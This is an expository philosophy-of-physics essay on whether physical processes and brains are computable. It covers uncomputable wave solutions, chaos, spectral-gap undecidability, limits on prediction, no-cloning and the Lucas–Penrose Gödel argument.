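Suppose a new theory implied that a device always reports correctly, within an hour, whether a program will ever stop. We could detect a mistake by running a program on an ordinary computer and seeing it stop after the device had reported that it never would. If the theory survived many tests like this and made other successful predictions, physicists would have reason to trust the device even in cases they couldn't check. Deutsch points out that we similarly trust pocket calculators because we believe the physics behind their design, since checking one calculator against another only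 shows whether the two agree.

The best-known candidate for a counterexample comes from an old and familiar theory. Pour-El and Richards (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data*, studied the standard equation for waves in three dimensions:

$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial t^2} = \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial y^2} + \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial z^2}$$

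Here *u* is the height of the wave, or more generally its strength, at each point and time. They proved that a wave can start with a computable shape and later have an uncomputable one.

A simplified construction shows how this can happen. Suppose the wave starts at rest, travels at one metre per second, and has the same height $f(r)$ everywhere at a distance *r* from some centre. Parts of the wave then converge on the centre from all sides. After *t* seconds, the height at the centre is

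$$u(0,t) = f(t) + t\,f'(t)$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the starting shape. So the height at the centre after one second depends on how steep the wave was one metre out.

Now number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run them all side by side, a few steps of each in turn. Let $a(n)$ be the number of the *n*th program to stop. Around $r = 1$, build the starting shape from ripples, one for each program that stops:

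$$f(r) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-a(n)}\,\frac{\sin\big(2^n(r-1)\big)}{2^n}$$

The *n*th ripple is less than $2^{-n}$ high. Adding up the first 20 ripples therefore gives the starting height to within a millionth, and adding more gives it as precisely as you like, so the starting shape is computable. But the slope of the *n*th ripple at $r=1$ is $2^{-a(n)}$, which doesn't depend on how late the program stops. If program 3 stops only after a trillion years, its ripple will be far too low to notice, yet it will add ⅛ to the slope.

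The ripples all have zero height at $r=1$, so the height at the centre after one second is just the total slope:

$$u(0,1) = 2^{-a(1)} + 2^{-a(2)} + 2^{-a(3)} + \cdots$$

The *k*th binary digit of this number is 1 if program *k* eventually stops and 0 if it never does. A program that could calculate the number to any precision would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

### Why nobody expects to build the wave

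The ripples soon become too fine for any real material. In the construction above, the 35th ripple has a wavelength of about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the size of an atom. Air and water cannot carry ripples finer than their molecules, and the wave equation only approximates how such materials behave.

If a perfectly continuous medium did exist, it might still not make a computer more powerful than a Turing machine. Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considers three ways to use it as one and finds that none works.

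1. The experimenter could try to prepare the starting wave exactly. But its definition involves infinitely many conditions, and measurements can guarantee only finitely many of them.
2. The experimenter could prepare a series of waves whose heights match the ideal shape more and more closely. But their slopes may still be badly wrong, so the later heights need not approach the right answer.
3. The experimenter could match the slopes as well as the heights. The later heights would then approach the right answer, but no program can supply the slopes to aim for. The experimenter would need the uncomputable information before starting.

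In the third case, the uncomputability is already in the slopes of the starting wave, and the wave's motion only moves it to the centre. Weihrauch and Zhong (1999) prove in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* that a program can calculate the later heights if it receives the starting slopes along with the starting heights. Earman reports a related result by Pour-El and Richards themselves, that computable starting waves always lead to computable later ones if closeness between waves means a small difference in energy. By that standard, the rippled starting shape above wouldn't count as computable, because even a very low ripple carries a lot of energy if it is steep enough.

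nLab's *computable physics* accordingly treats the apparent violation of the thesis as a question of which definition of computability suits physics. The energy definition has a good claim, since a difference in energy is something that physical systems respond to. It is still a choice, however, and the original theorem is correct.

The problem doesn't arise for a stretched string. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) gives d'Alembert's solution, which uses the starting heights at two points and an integral of the starting speeds between them. Because the solution doesn't use slopes, computable starting data give a computable result. Even so, calculating the integral may take too long for practical prediction. For quantum theory, Weihrauch cites a proof by Zhong that the evolution of a single particle under the Schrödinger equation is also computable, given a suitable way of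 representing its state.

Engineers do have some reason to worry about results like Pour-El and Richards's. Boche and Pohl prove that no algorithm can always detect from a computable starting wave that the later wave will be uncomputable, so engineers can't rely on simulation software to warn them. But Boche and Pohl prove the same kind of result for simple electrical circuits, so the problem isn't specific to brains.

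Other proposed devices fail because they need infinite precision or infinite time. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey includes one proposal that is closer to the brain, a neural network whose connection strengths are exact real numbers. It could compute any function from strings of 0s and 1s to yes-or-no answers, including uncomputable ones. But someone would have to set at least one connection to an uncomputable value and keep it there with unlimited precision. Synapses are noisy and change from moment to moment, so they are poor candidates for this.

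### The doubling map

Critics of computational theories of mind often appeal to chaos. In a comment on *Transcendental Territory*, the blogger writes that "chaos destroys calculation". Gisin's toy system, the doubling map, shows that it doesn't:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; 2x \bmod 1$$

Each step deletes the leading binary digit, so if we know only the first 50 digits of the starting position, we have none left after 50 steps.

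| Steps | Digits still known | Position known to within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.000000000000001 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.000000001 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0 | The whole range from 0 to 1 |

After 50 steps we know nothing about where the point is. But if we start with 1,010 binary digits, we can find ten digits of its position after 1,000 steps by deleting the first thousand. The calculation is very easy. Chaos prevents prediction because nobody can measure a starting position to 1,010 binary digits.

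A carelessly written program can make the system look uncomputable. Standard software stores about 53 binary digits of a number and fills in zeros after that, so within about 53 steps it will usually show the point stuck at 0, regardless of where the real point is. Storing more digits fixes this.

Almost every starting point is an uncomputable number. For such a point, no program can generate the endless record of whether the point is in the left or right half without input data, because that record is the number's digits. But any finite stretch of the path follows from finitely many digits. If a brain were chaotic in this way, we couldn't forecast its thoughts for long, but a program with enough data about its present state could still calculate them as far ahead as anyone specified.

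### Random is not the same as uncomputable

If some events happen by chance, no amount of data about the present determines the future. Suppose a detector watches a radioactive sample forever, recording a 1 for each second in which an atom decays and a 0 for every other second. The sequence will be uncomputable with probability one, because there are far more endless sequences than programs. Pruss (2022) applies the same reasoning to coin tosses to argue that the physical thesis is very likely false. The argument assumes that if someone tossed a coin each day forever, there is a fact about how every toss would land.

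A random sequence, unlike a solution to the halting problem, isn't the answer to any question posed in advance. A second sample prepared in the same way would give a different sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Turing's 1950 observation that a machine with a random element can do more than one without, but adds that doing more is not the same as computing more.

Physics gives the probability of each outcome for the sample, and these probabilities can be computable even if the outcomes are not. *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* (2012) treats a noisy detector this way. The detector's possible histories form a branching tree that a program can generate, although some infinite branches are uncomputable.

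If quantum chance affects which neurons fire, a program can't be sure to reproduce what one particular person will say next. But a program that calculated the right probabilities and used a random source to sample from them could produce replies that the person might equally well have given. No test of the person's behaviour would show which replies came from the program. The program wouldn't copy one actual history, but Deutsch's principle requires only the same statistics. For step (6), a critic needs probabilities that no program can calculate, and ordinary chance doesn't supply them.

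### An argument about David Pearce

The philosopher David Pearce holds that the Schrödinger equation fully describes how everything behaves, but that physics leaves out the intrinsic nature of things. He also thinks that consciousness depends on quantum states of the brain. In an online discussion of these views, one participant took Pearce to be saying that consciousness depends on uncomputable physics. Another pointed out that Pearce's claim about the Schrödinger equation suggests the opposite.

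The first participant defended this reading with a dilemma. If a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, it can simulate a human being, and the simulation will be conscious. If it can't, there can be no simulation of a human being, conscious or not. The participant concluded that it would be incoherent to say a computer could simulate a person without the simulation being conscious.

The first half of the dilemma also assumes that an accurate simulation has every property of the original, which the physical Church–Turing thesis does not imply. If we replaced "conscious" with "hot", the same reasoning would show that nobody can coherently describe a simulation that models a fire accurately but stays cool.

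Two claims are consistent if there is a possible situation in which both are true. Suppose that all the laws of physics are computable and that only things with a metabolism are conscious. A computer could then calculate everything a brain does without being conscious, because it has no metabolism. The second supposition may well be false, but it doesn't contradict the first. So Penrose's position B, that brains can be simulated but the simulations are not conscious, is consistent.

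The participant also complained that any difference between a brain and its perfect simulation would have to be mysterious and non-physical. This doesn't follow either, because the two could differ in metabolism or heat, which are both physical. The complaint works better against the view that the difference lies in a hidden intrinsic nature, since that would not explain why anyone talks about experience. This makes the view implausible, but it could still be coherent.

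Some functionalists make the opposite mistake and argue that the mind must be a computation because a computer could simulate the brain. Programs can also model rivers and galaxies, but that doesn't make a river or a galaxy a computation. *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) examines the best-known arguments from the Church–Turing thesis to a computational theory of mind and finds them unsound.

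To repair the step from (5) to (6), a critic would have to show that the brain follows a law whose results no program could calculate, even with unlimited data about the brain's present state. Its uncomputable effects would have to survive noise, unlike the finely tuned ripples of the uncomputable wave, and influence what people do. Anyone with evidence for such a law could argue for (6) directly, without claiming that descriptions leave something out or that running a program is not enough for consciousness.

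## Whether the limits of physical modelling are limits of nature

Some writers think that logic and physics already supply such evidence. They cite proofs that no algorithm can answer certain questions about matter, that no device can fully predict a world it belongs to, and that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Critics reply that these results limit only what anyone can find out, which is true of the first two. The third limits what can happen, but a process that nobody can copy may still follow laws that a program can calculate.

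### A gap that no algorithm can find

A quantum system can have only certain energies. Its *spectral gap* is the difference between the lowest energy and the next lowest, and it affects much of how a material behaves at low temperatures. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system has one.

The proof concerns a square grid of identical particles. Each particle affects only its nearest neighbours, by the same rule everywhere, and three finite tables of numbers specify that rule. The system is *gapped* if the gap between its lowest energy and the next stays above some fixed size however large the grid becomes. It is *gapless* if the energies above the lowest one merge into a continuous range as the grid grows without limit. The proof links these two cases to the halting problem.

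1. For every whole number *n*, Cubitt and colleagues write a rule for the particles that has the binary digits of *n* hidden in one of its angles.
2. They choose the rule so that the grid's lowest-energy state contains a record of a computation. The computation reads *n* from the angle, and then a universal Turing machine runs with *n* as its input.
3. A single record would make too little difference to the energy of a huge grid. So the rule also forces the particles into a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains squares of sizes 4, 16, 64 and so on. Each square has its own record along one edge, and larger squares have room for longer computations.
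4. A machine that halts costs a little extra energy. If the universal machine halts on *n*, every large enough square adds this cost, the total grows with the grid, and the system ends up with a gap of at least 1. If the machine never halts, the system is gapless.

An algorithm that could always detect the gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

The theorem depends on the grid being infinite. The energies of a finite grid are the solutions of a finite, though enormous, set of equations, so a program can calculate them, and therefore the gap, to any precision. But no program can work out, for every *n*, what happens as the grid grows forever. Cubitt and colleagues point out that a grid may look gapless at every size physicists try and then suddenly acquire a gap at a larger size that no general method can calculate. This is a problem for anyone who extrapolates from small samples to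 infinite ones, but a brain is finite, so a program that simulates one doesn't have to do that.

Cubitt and colleagues also prove a result about proof. Given any consistent axioms for mathematics that a program can list, there are particular grids for which the axioms neither prove nor rule out a gap. This doesn't make the answer for such a grid uncomputable. Of the two programs "print yes" and "print no", one gives the right answer, even if nobody can show which. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) concerns another property of quantum systems, for which, as its title indicates, proof fails although an algorithm exists. (A system is frustration-free if its lowest-energy state also gives each separate interaction its lowest energy.)

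The undecidable systems are highly artificial, as Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge, and at least some of them are also fragile. A later proof extended the theorem to one-dimensional chains, in which marker particles divide the chain into segments that each hold a run of the machine. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) adds a small energy penalty to every marker. In the original chain, the energy a segment saves almost exactly cancels the energy its marker adds, and the result depends on a tiny remainder that shrinks very fast as the segments get longer. Any fixed extra penalty, however small, outweighs this remainder beyond a certain length, so a machine that needs a longer segment to halt no longer affects the gap. A program can calculate this length, check every chain up to it, and correctly report whether there is a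 gap.

It is unclear whether the two-dimensional systems are fragile too. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia suspect that no equally simple change would disrupt these systems, because the tile pattern is so rigid. But even a robust version of the theorem would apply only to infinite grids.

### From unprovable to impossible to simulate

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) nevertheless use results of this kind in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* to argue that our universe cannot be a computer simulation. Their argument isn't specific to brains, but if it worked, it would refute the physical Church–Turing thesis. It runs roughly as follows.

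1. A final theory of physics, from which space and time themselves would emerge, would consist of finitely many axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences from them. It would have to be consistent and to include arithmetic.
2. Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 apply to any such theory. Some true statements in its language have no proof within it, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski showed that it also cannot define truth for its own statements. Gregory Chaitin showed that it can prove only limited facts about how complex particular strings of digits are.
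3. Some of the unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. A complete account of reality therefore needs a non-algorithmic part, a "truth predicate" that certifies truths no mechanical procedure could list.
5. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it can reproduce only the algorithmic part.
6. So the universe isn't a simulation. Faizal and colleagues call the idea "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

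Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies with a counterexample, John Conway's *Game of Life*. It takes place on an endless grid of squares, each live or dead. At every step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead square becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. For example, three live squares in a row alternate forever between a row and a column.

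These rules are simple enough for a child to apply, but some starting patterns behave like a universal Turing machine, so no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. A computer can still find the game's thousandth step by applying the rules a thousand times, without determining whether the pattern will eventually settle.

The argument of Faizal and colleagues fails between steps 2 and 5. Gödel's theorem limits what a theory can prove about a process, but a simulation has to carry out the process, which doesn't require proving anything about it. Unprovable truths about the process also hold in the simulation. Suppose a pattern in the Game of Life never settles down, and no accepted axioms prove this. The pattern still never settles down when a computer runs it.

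Step 3 has a problem of its own. Physicists don't expect to derive a particular object's state from the laws alone. Newton's laws don't imply that Mars has two moons, because that also depends on how the solar system began. A black hole's state likewise depends on what fell into it, so failing to derive that state from its axioms doesn't make a theory incomplete in Gödel's sense. Faizal and colleagues also overstate Chaitin's theorem when they say it makes every sentence above a certain complexity undecidable. The statement that a random billion-digit number equals itself is extremely complex, since nobody can write it more briefly, but trivial to prove.

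Faizal and colleagues treat undecidable properties such as the spectral gap as empirical support for their truth predicate, but nobody has measured the gap of an infinite grid. They also suggest that the truth predicate acts in nature when gravity makes a quantum state collapse. The argument needs a claim like this about what happens in nature, but they don't name a measurement whose result no program could calculate.

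Redden says a simulation would have to fail only if the universe had to answer an undecidable question to get from one state to the next. This would be *hypercomputation*, or computation beyond the power of any Turing machine, and no one has shown that it occurs in nature. Redden partly relies on the Church–Turing thesis to rule it out, which is circular when the physical version of that thesis is in dispute. The reply therefore shows that the incompleteness of our theories is no reason to think a computer couldn't simulate the universe, without showing that one could.

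### Predicting a world from inside it

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the positions of all particles and all the forces acting on them, and could calculate the entire future. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that, even if classical physics were true, no calculating machine within the world could do this, because it could not fully predict its own future states.

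The physicist David Wolpert has since proved a very general version of this claim. Suppose an engineer wires a lamp to a prediction machine and, at eleven o'clock, asks the machine, "Will the lamp be on at noon?" The wiring turns the lamp on at noon if the machine has printed "no" and leaves it off if the machine has printed "yes", so either answer will be wrong.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, describes any such device by two functions. Let *u* be a complete history of the universe. Then *X*(*u*) is the way the device is set up in that history, including the question it has to answer, and *Y*(*u*) is its answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Suppose the device has to find out some quantity Γ(*u*). It *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setting *x* such that

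$$X(u)=x \;\Rightarrow\; \big(Y(u)=1 \text{ exactly when } \Gamma(u)=\gamma\big)$$

Let Γ(*u*) be −*Y*(*u*), the opposite of the device's answer, which corresponds to the lamp. For γ = 1, the device would need a setting in which its answer is 1 exactly when its answer is −1. No such setting exists, so every device fails to infer at least one quantity. This is a *diagonal argument*, like the proof that no program solves the halting problem.

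Wolpert's definition also covers devices that observe, remember or control things, so they have similar limits. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert stresses that the limits arise only because the device is part of the universe it is asked about. They don't depend on chaos or quantum chance, and they would apply even to a device that could solve the halting problem.

This last point shows that the limit has nothing to do with computability. A device more powerful than any Turing machine would still get the lamp wrong if its prediction controlled the lamp. An ordinary laptop with no connection to the wiring could predict the lamp correctly by simulating the prediction machine to find out what it would print. The lamp's state at noon is definite and easy to calculate, and only the device that controls the lamp is unable to print the correct prediction.

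Measurement has a similar limit. In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer showed that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether its laws are classical or quantum, deterministic or random. When the number of states is finite, this follows from counting them. Suppose a measuring instrument has a thousand possible states and the rest of the laboratory has two. The whole laboratory then has two thousand possible states, but the instrument can give only a thousand readings, so some readings must correspond to more than one state of the laboratory.

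These results apply to people. If someone tells you that you are about to raise your left hand, you can raise your right hand instead. But a cheap electronic circuit can also do the opposite of what someone predicts, so this ability gives no reason to think that brains do something computers can't. It also doesn't prevent an outsider from predicting what you will do and keeping the prediction secret.

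No computer we could build could simulate the whole universe, because it would have to be inside the universe. A defender of the uncomputability claim might cite this limit, but the physical Church–Turing thesis concerns whether some Turing machine could compute a process from enough data, not whether there is room to build the machine. The limit also doesn't apply to brains, which are the subject here, because a computer can be outside the brain it simulates.

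### States that nobody can copy

In a 1932 letter, Turing gave another reason for doubting that anyone could know the exact state of the universe: our instruments are "made of atoms and electrons themselves". Part of this worry is now a theorem of quantum theory.

A *qubit* is the simplest kind of quantum system. It has two basic states, written $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, but can also be in a combination $\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle$. Measuring it gives 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$, and usually destroys the original combination, so one measurement reveals very little about α and β. By the *no-cloning theorem*, no physical process can take a qubit in an unknown state and produce two qubits that are both in that state.

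*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* includes a short proof. Suppose that a machine copies the basic states correctly, turning $|0\rangle$ into $|0\rangle|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ into $|1\rangle|1\rangle$. Quantum laws are linear, meaning that they act on each part of a combination separately. The machine must therefore turn $\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle$ into

$$\alpha|0\rangle|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle|1\rangle$$

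But the state of two genuine copies would also contain $|0\rangle|1\rangle$ and $|1\rangle|0\rangle$, each multiplied by αβ, because each qubit could independently turn out to be 0 or 1. The two states are the same only if α or β is zero. If both equal $1/\sqrt2$, the two qubits from the machine always give the same result when measured, whereas two genuine copies would give different results half the time.

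This limit is ontological, because no process can copy an unknown qubit, whether or not anyone is trying to learn something from it. Someone who knows how a qubit was prepared can prepare another. Quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown state from one place to another, but it always destroys the original.

Aaronson suggests that the theorem might matter for minds because of puzzles about what would follow if a conscious mind were software. In the 2016 talk, he asks whether you could blackmail an AI by threatening to torture a thousand copies of it, on the grounds that it should then expect to be one of the copies. Another puzzle is whether there are three minds when a computer runs the same code three times to catch errors. These puzzles would disappear if nobody could copy a conscious mind.

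*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* describes one way the limits of physical modelling could be limits of nature. Some qubits might have existed since the Big Bang without their state ever depending on anything large enough to measure without disturbing it. Nobody could predict what these *freebits* would do, or even give the odds. If one reached a brain, it might affect whether a sodium channel in a neuron opened. Chaos could then magnify the effect until the neuron fired and the person made a different decision.

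Aaronson presents this as a possibility and lists what could refute it. The magnification might take too long to affect decisions, or the freebit might leave other traces that an observer could use to predict its effect. The best-known candidates for carrying freebits are photons left over from the early universe, but they date from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and a deep mine would shield a person from them. Physicists might also find that every qubit reaching us depends on something measurable, in which case there are no freebits.

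Even if the freebit picture is right, it doesn't make the brain uncomputable. Aaronson sees no reason to think that brains, or any other physical systems, solve uncomputable problems. Freebits follow the ordinary laws of quantum theory, and a program given their starting states could calculate what they would do, but nobody can get those states. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* allows that engineers could use harmless measurements to build a digital imitation of someone, which might fool the person's closest relatives for decades.

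In the talk, Aaronson says that on this picture a conscious thing would have to carry out the right computations and also keep magnifying tiny, unrecorded events from the early universe into large ones. This is a version of the insufficiency claim, though Aaronson accepts the physical Church–Turing thesis.

Being uncopyable and being uncomputable are independent properties. Researchers have studied *quantum copy-protection*, in which a customer receives a quantum state that can run a certain program but can't feasibly be used to make another such state. The program may be an ordinary one, so an object can be uncopyable even though everything it computes is computable. Conversely, no Turing machine could generate an endless tape listing which programs halt, but a simple machine could copy such a tape one symbol at a time.

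### Two Alices

The patent lawyer Andrew Knight argues directly from whether conscious states can be copied to whether they can be computed. In *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, Knight (2025) derives a contradiction from three assumptions about a person called Alice. The first is that some physical state, perhaps that of her brain, is enough to produce her conscious state. The second is that whoever that physical state produces is Alice, and that she remains the same person as the state develops. The third is that the same physical state can be created again elsewhere.

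1. Someone records Alice's physical state, destroys the original, and creates two copies. They are so far apart that no signal can travel between them during the experiment.
2. By the first two assumptions, each copy is Alice.
3. The copies open their eyes and see different things. Alice must then experience one view, both views or neither.
4. She can't experience neither, because each copy is enough to produce her experience whatever happens to the other.
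5. She can't experience both, because what happens in one place depends only on conditions there, and nothing has arrived from the other place.
6. She can't experience just one, because nothing could select it. According to special relativity, there is no fact about which of two such distant events came first, and neither copy could send a signal to stop the other.

Knight gives a similar argument for copies made at different times, in which Alice's present experience would depend on whether someone later made another copy. He concludes that either conscious states can't be copied or people don't have lasting identities of the kind he assumes, and he thinks the first is much more likely.

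Many philosophers would object to step 2. If the copying worked, each copy might continue Alice's life without being the same person as the other. There would then be two people having two experiences, and no single Alice who had to have both. Derek Parfit defended a view of this kind in 1971. Knight replies that Parfit's argument is circular because it assumes that copying is possible. But Knight's own argument also assumes this, in order to derive a contradiction, so he can't ignore an answer that avoids the contradiction.

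Knight also argues that science depends on lasting identity, since a scientist who designs an experiment must expect to be the same person who reads the results. But science needs reliable records rather than lasting identity. The pitch-drop experiment at the University of Queensland began in 1927, and two of the people who ran it have died, but their successors could still use the results.

If nobody can copy a conscious state, Knight is right that running a program isn't enough to produce one. Anyone can run a program twice, so if running a program were enough to produce Alice's conscious state, anyone could produce that state twice. Knight allows, however, that an algorithm might still produce a kind of consciousness that has no lasting identity.

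This supports step (5) of the six-step argument. Knight's earlier paper, *Killing Science Fiction* (2019), goes further, concluding that consciousness "is not algorithmic" and that a digital computer could not even simulate a conscious state. The second conclusion doesn't follow in the sense of "simulate" that matters for step (6). A program that tracked Alice's brain would calculate what her neurons did next. Running it on a thousand computers would produce a thousand copies of the calculation, but not a thousand Alices, unless running the program is enough to create her, which Knight denies. His argument gives no reason to think that the calculation would be wrong.

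### What remains if the model is perfect

Critics can use these distinctions to pose a dilemma for anyone who says that a brain exceeds every model of it. Either the brain exceeds the model only because the model lacks detail, or it would exceed even a perfect model.

If a model leaves out detail, a better model narrows the gap, just as adding friction improved the equation for the pendulum. The no-cloning theorem complicates this, because some details of a particular brain may be permanently out of reach. But those details would be starting data, and computability concerns what a program could calculate once it had the data. Showing that the brain's *laws* were uncomputable would take a further argument.

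If a program modelled the brain and gave every physical quantity to any required precision, a remaining gap between the brain and the model would make no difference to any physical prediction. The gap couldn't be a reason to call the brain's behaviour uncomputable, because the program would have computed that behaviour.

A defender might answer that a perfect model needn't be a program. It could be a set of equations that no program can solve, like the equation for the wave whose later height encodes the halting problem. That's fair, but then the gap between a process and its description doesn't explain why the process is uncomputable. The equation and the starting shape describe that wave completely, yet its later height is uncomputable. If a brain were uncomputable in this way, the reason would be the law it followed, which would be part of its description.

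The defenders' best answer is that the gap between a process and its description remains even if the description predicts the process perfectly. Searle and Lerchner, for example, can agree that a perfect model would predict everything a brain does, because they deny only that running the model would produce consciousness. Similarly, a forecast of rain can be exactly right without producing rain, and nobody considers that a fault in the forecast.

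The answer is good, but the example of rain makes the problem look easier than it is. We can tell rain from a forecast by putting a hand out of the window. Instruments can also detect differences between a brain and a computer simulating it, such as their chemistry, but no instrument shows which of those differences matter for experience. Aaronson insists in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that any important difference between brains and computers must correspond to something empirical. A defender of the answer can reply that people know about their own experiences without inferring them from measurements. That is a reason to take experience seriously, but it doesn't show whether a computer has any.

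The answer also requires giving up step (6) as a claim about behaviour, because a gap unrelated to prediction changes no inputs or outputs.

A defender of step (6) could still say that the uncomputable results are the experiences themselves. A perfect physical model might give the state of every neuron without stating what any of it feels like. But a program might still be able to calculate what the model leaves out. If Russell was right that a "dictionary" could connect brain states with experiences, a program that contained the dictionary could look up the description of each experience and print it, though the program might feel nothing as it did so. To show that experiences were uncomputable, the defender would have to show that no program could contain or generate such a dictionary, and the difference between a process and its description is no reason to believe that.

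## Whether human reasoning shows that brains do more than compute

The most direct way to support step (6) is to find something people can do that no program could. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later Penrose, thought they had found it in mathematics. Their argument starts from Gödel's theorem about unprovable truths and doesn't rely on the difference between a process and its description.

### Gödel's theorem and the argument from it

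A *formal system* consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that if a consistent system includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, it leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved.

Gödel showed how to construct such a truth for any system F. He used numbers to encode formulas and proofs, which let him write a statement about whole numbers that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". Logicians call it F's *Gödel sentence*, G(F). If F proved G(F), G(F) would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood. So if F is sound, it doesn't prove G(F), which means G(F) is true. According to IAI TV's *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, Penrose needs only this basic version. Adding G(F) to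 the axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that no machine is an adequate model of a mind.

1. A machine has a limited number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine can't produce G(F) as true.
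3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. So that machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
5. The same reasoning applies to any other machine, including one with G(F) added.

Lucas compares his argument to a game in which an opponent proposes a machine and Lucas finds one thing it can't do. He doesn't claim that minds are better than machines overall.

Penrose gave his version in books published in 1989 and 1994. It uses the halting problem and applies to mathematicians as a group. Stapp sets it out in detail in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, and a shortened form follows.

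1. Number all the computations that act on a single whole number, and let $C_q(n)$ be the *q*th of them acting on *n*.
2. Suppose that one sound program, A, contains every method by which mathematicians can establish that a computation never stops. Given *q* and *n*, A stops only if $C_q(n)$ never stops.
3. When both numbers are the same, $A(n,n)$ is itself a computation acting on a single number. It must therefore be somewhere on the list, say at position *k*, so that $A(n,n)=C_k(n)$.
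4. Now let *n* be *k*. Then $A(k,k)$ and $C_k(k)$ are the same computation. If it stopped, step 2 would imply that it never stops. So it never stops.
5. Mathematicians who know that A is sound can follow this reasoning, so they know that $C_k(k)$ never stops. But A can't establish this, because it never stops on this question.

A therefore doesn't contain all their methods. Penrose concludes that "Human mathematicians are not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true, and Chalmers agrees. This only rules out algorithms that mathematicians can know are sound, so they could still be using one that is unsound, or one that is sound although they can't know it.

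### Whether people know that they are consistent

F can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. But by Gödel's second theorem, F can't prove that it is consistent, so a person does better than F only by knowing that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam raised this problem with Lucas before the 1961 paper appeared.

The argument requires a person to recognise the consistency of the particular formal system that matches their own reasoning. Campero and colleagues summarise it as relying on people's ability to intuit the consistency of many formal systems, but that ability isn't enough. Aaronson says he is very confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and that the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent too, but he has no idea when someone adds a very strong further axiom about infinite sets. He makes these judgements by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't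 prevent a program from doing the same. Turing had similarly replied that there is no reason to expect a machine to be infallible when people aren't.

Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that 2 and 2 make 5, whereas people are selective about what they assert and drop contradictions when they notice them. This is a good argument that people don't reason like such a system, but it doesn't show that human reasoning is free of hidden contradictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* adds that people might follow a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything.

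Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, presents the reply as a dilemma. We ask the person who proposes a machine whether it can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and a poor model of a mind. If it can't, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and so its Gödel sentence is true. However, the person may not know the answer. If they do, their answer gives Lucas information the machine lacks, and a machine given that information could draw the same conclusion. More generally, Chalmers points out that a contradiction arises only if F could know without outside help that it is consistent.

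*Provability of Consistency* (2026) denies that machines have this limitation. It argues that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert intended, and that Gödel's unprovable sentence is stronger than consistency requires. Even if that is right, arithmetic still can't prove its Gödel sentence, so a supporter of Lucas could restate his argument using that sentence alone.

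### Errors and the ideal mathematician

Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but his argument is about what they could establish in principle. He says that mistakes are correctable because there is an ideal standard to measure them against, and that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were unsound at its foundations. He considers whether mathematicians could be computational even though the ideal they aim at is not, but asks how they could then get anywhere near that ideal.

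A simple program can approach an uncomputable ideal. It labels every program as never stopping, runs them all side by side, and removes the label from any that stops, so that eventually every false label is removed and only true ones remain. No Turing machine can list exactly the programs that never stop, but this program approaches that list by correcting its mistakes. It can't determine at any given moment which labels are final. Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems*, calls sets that a machine can approach in this way "stably computable". So even if mathematicians approach an uncomputable ideal, that wouldn't show that their brains do anything uncomputable.

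Savelyev also extends Gödel's theorems to such self-correcting systems. Suppose that the statements of arithmetic humanity would eventually settle on include the standard axioms and meet a condition somewhat stronger than consistency. Then either something in the brain is uncomputable or there is a truth of arithmetic that humanity will never prove. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a similar conclusion, that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems of arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable. He thought the second option was false but had no proof. Savelyev thinks that anyone who insists the brain is computable has to accept the second option.

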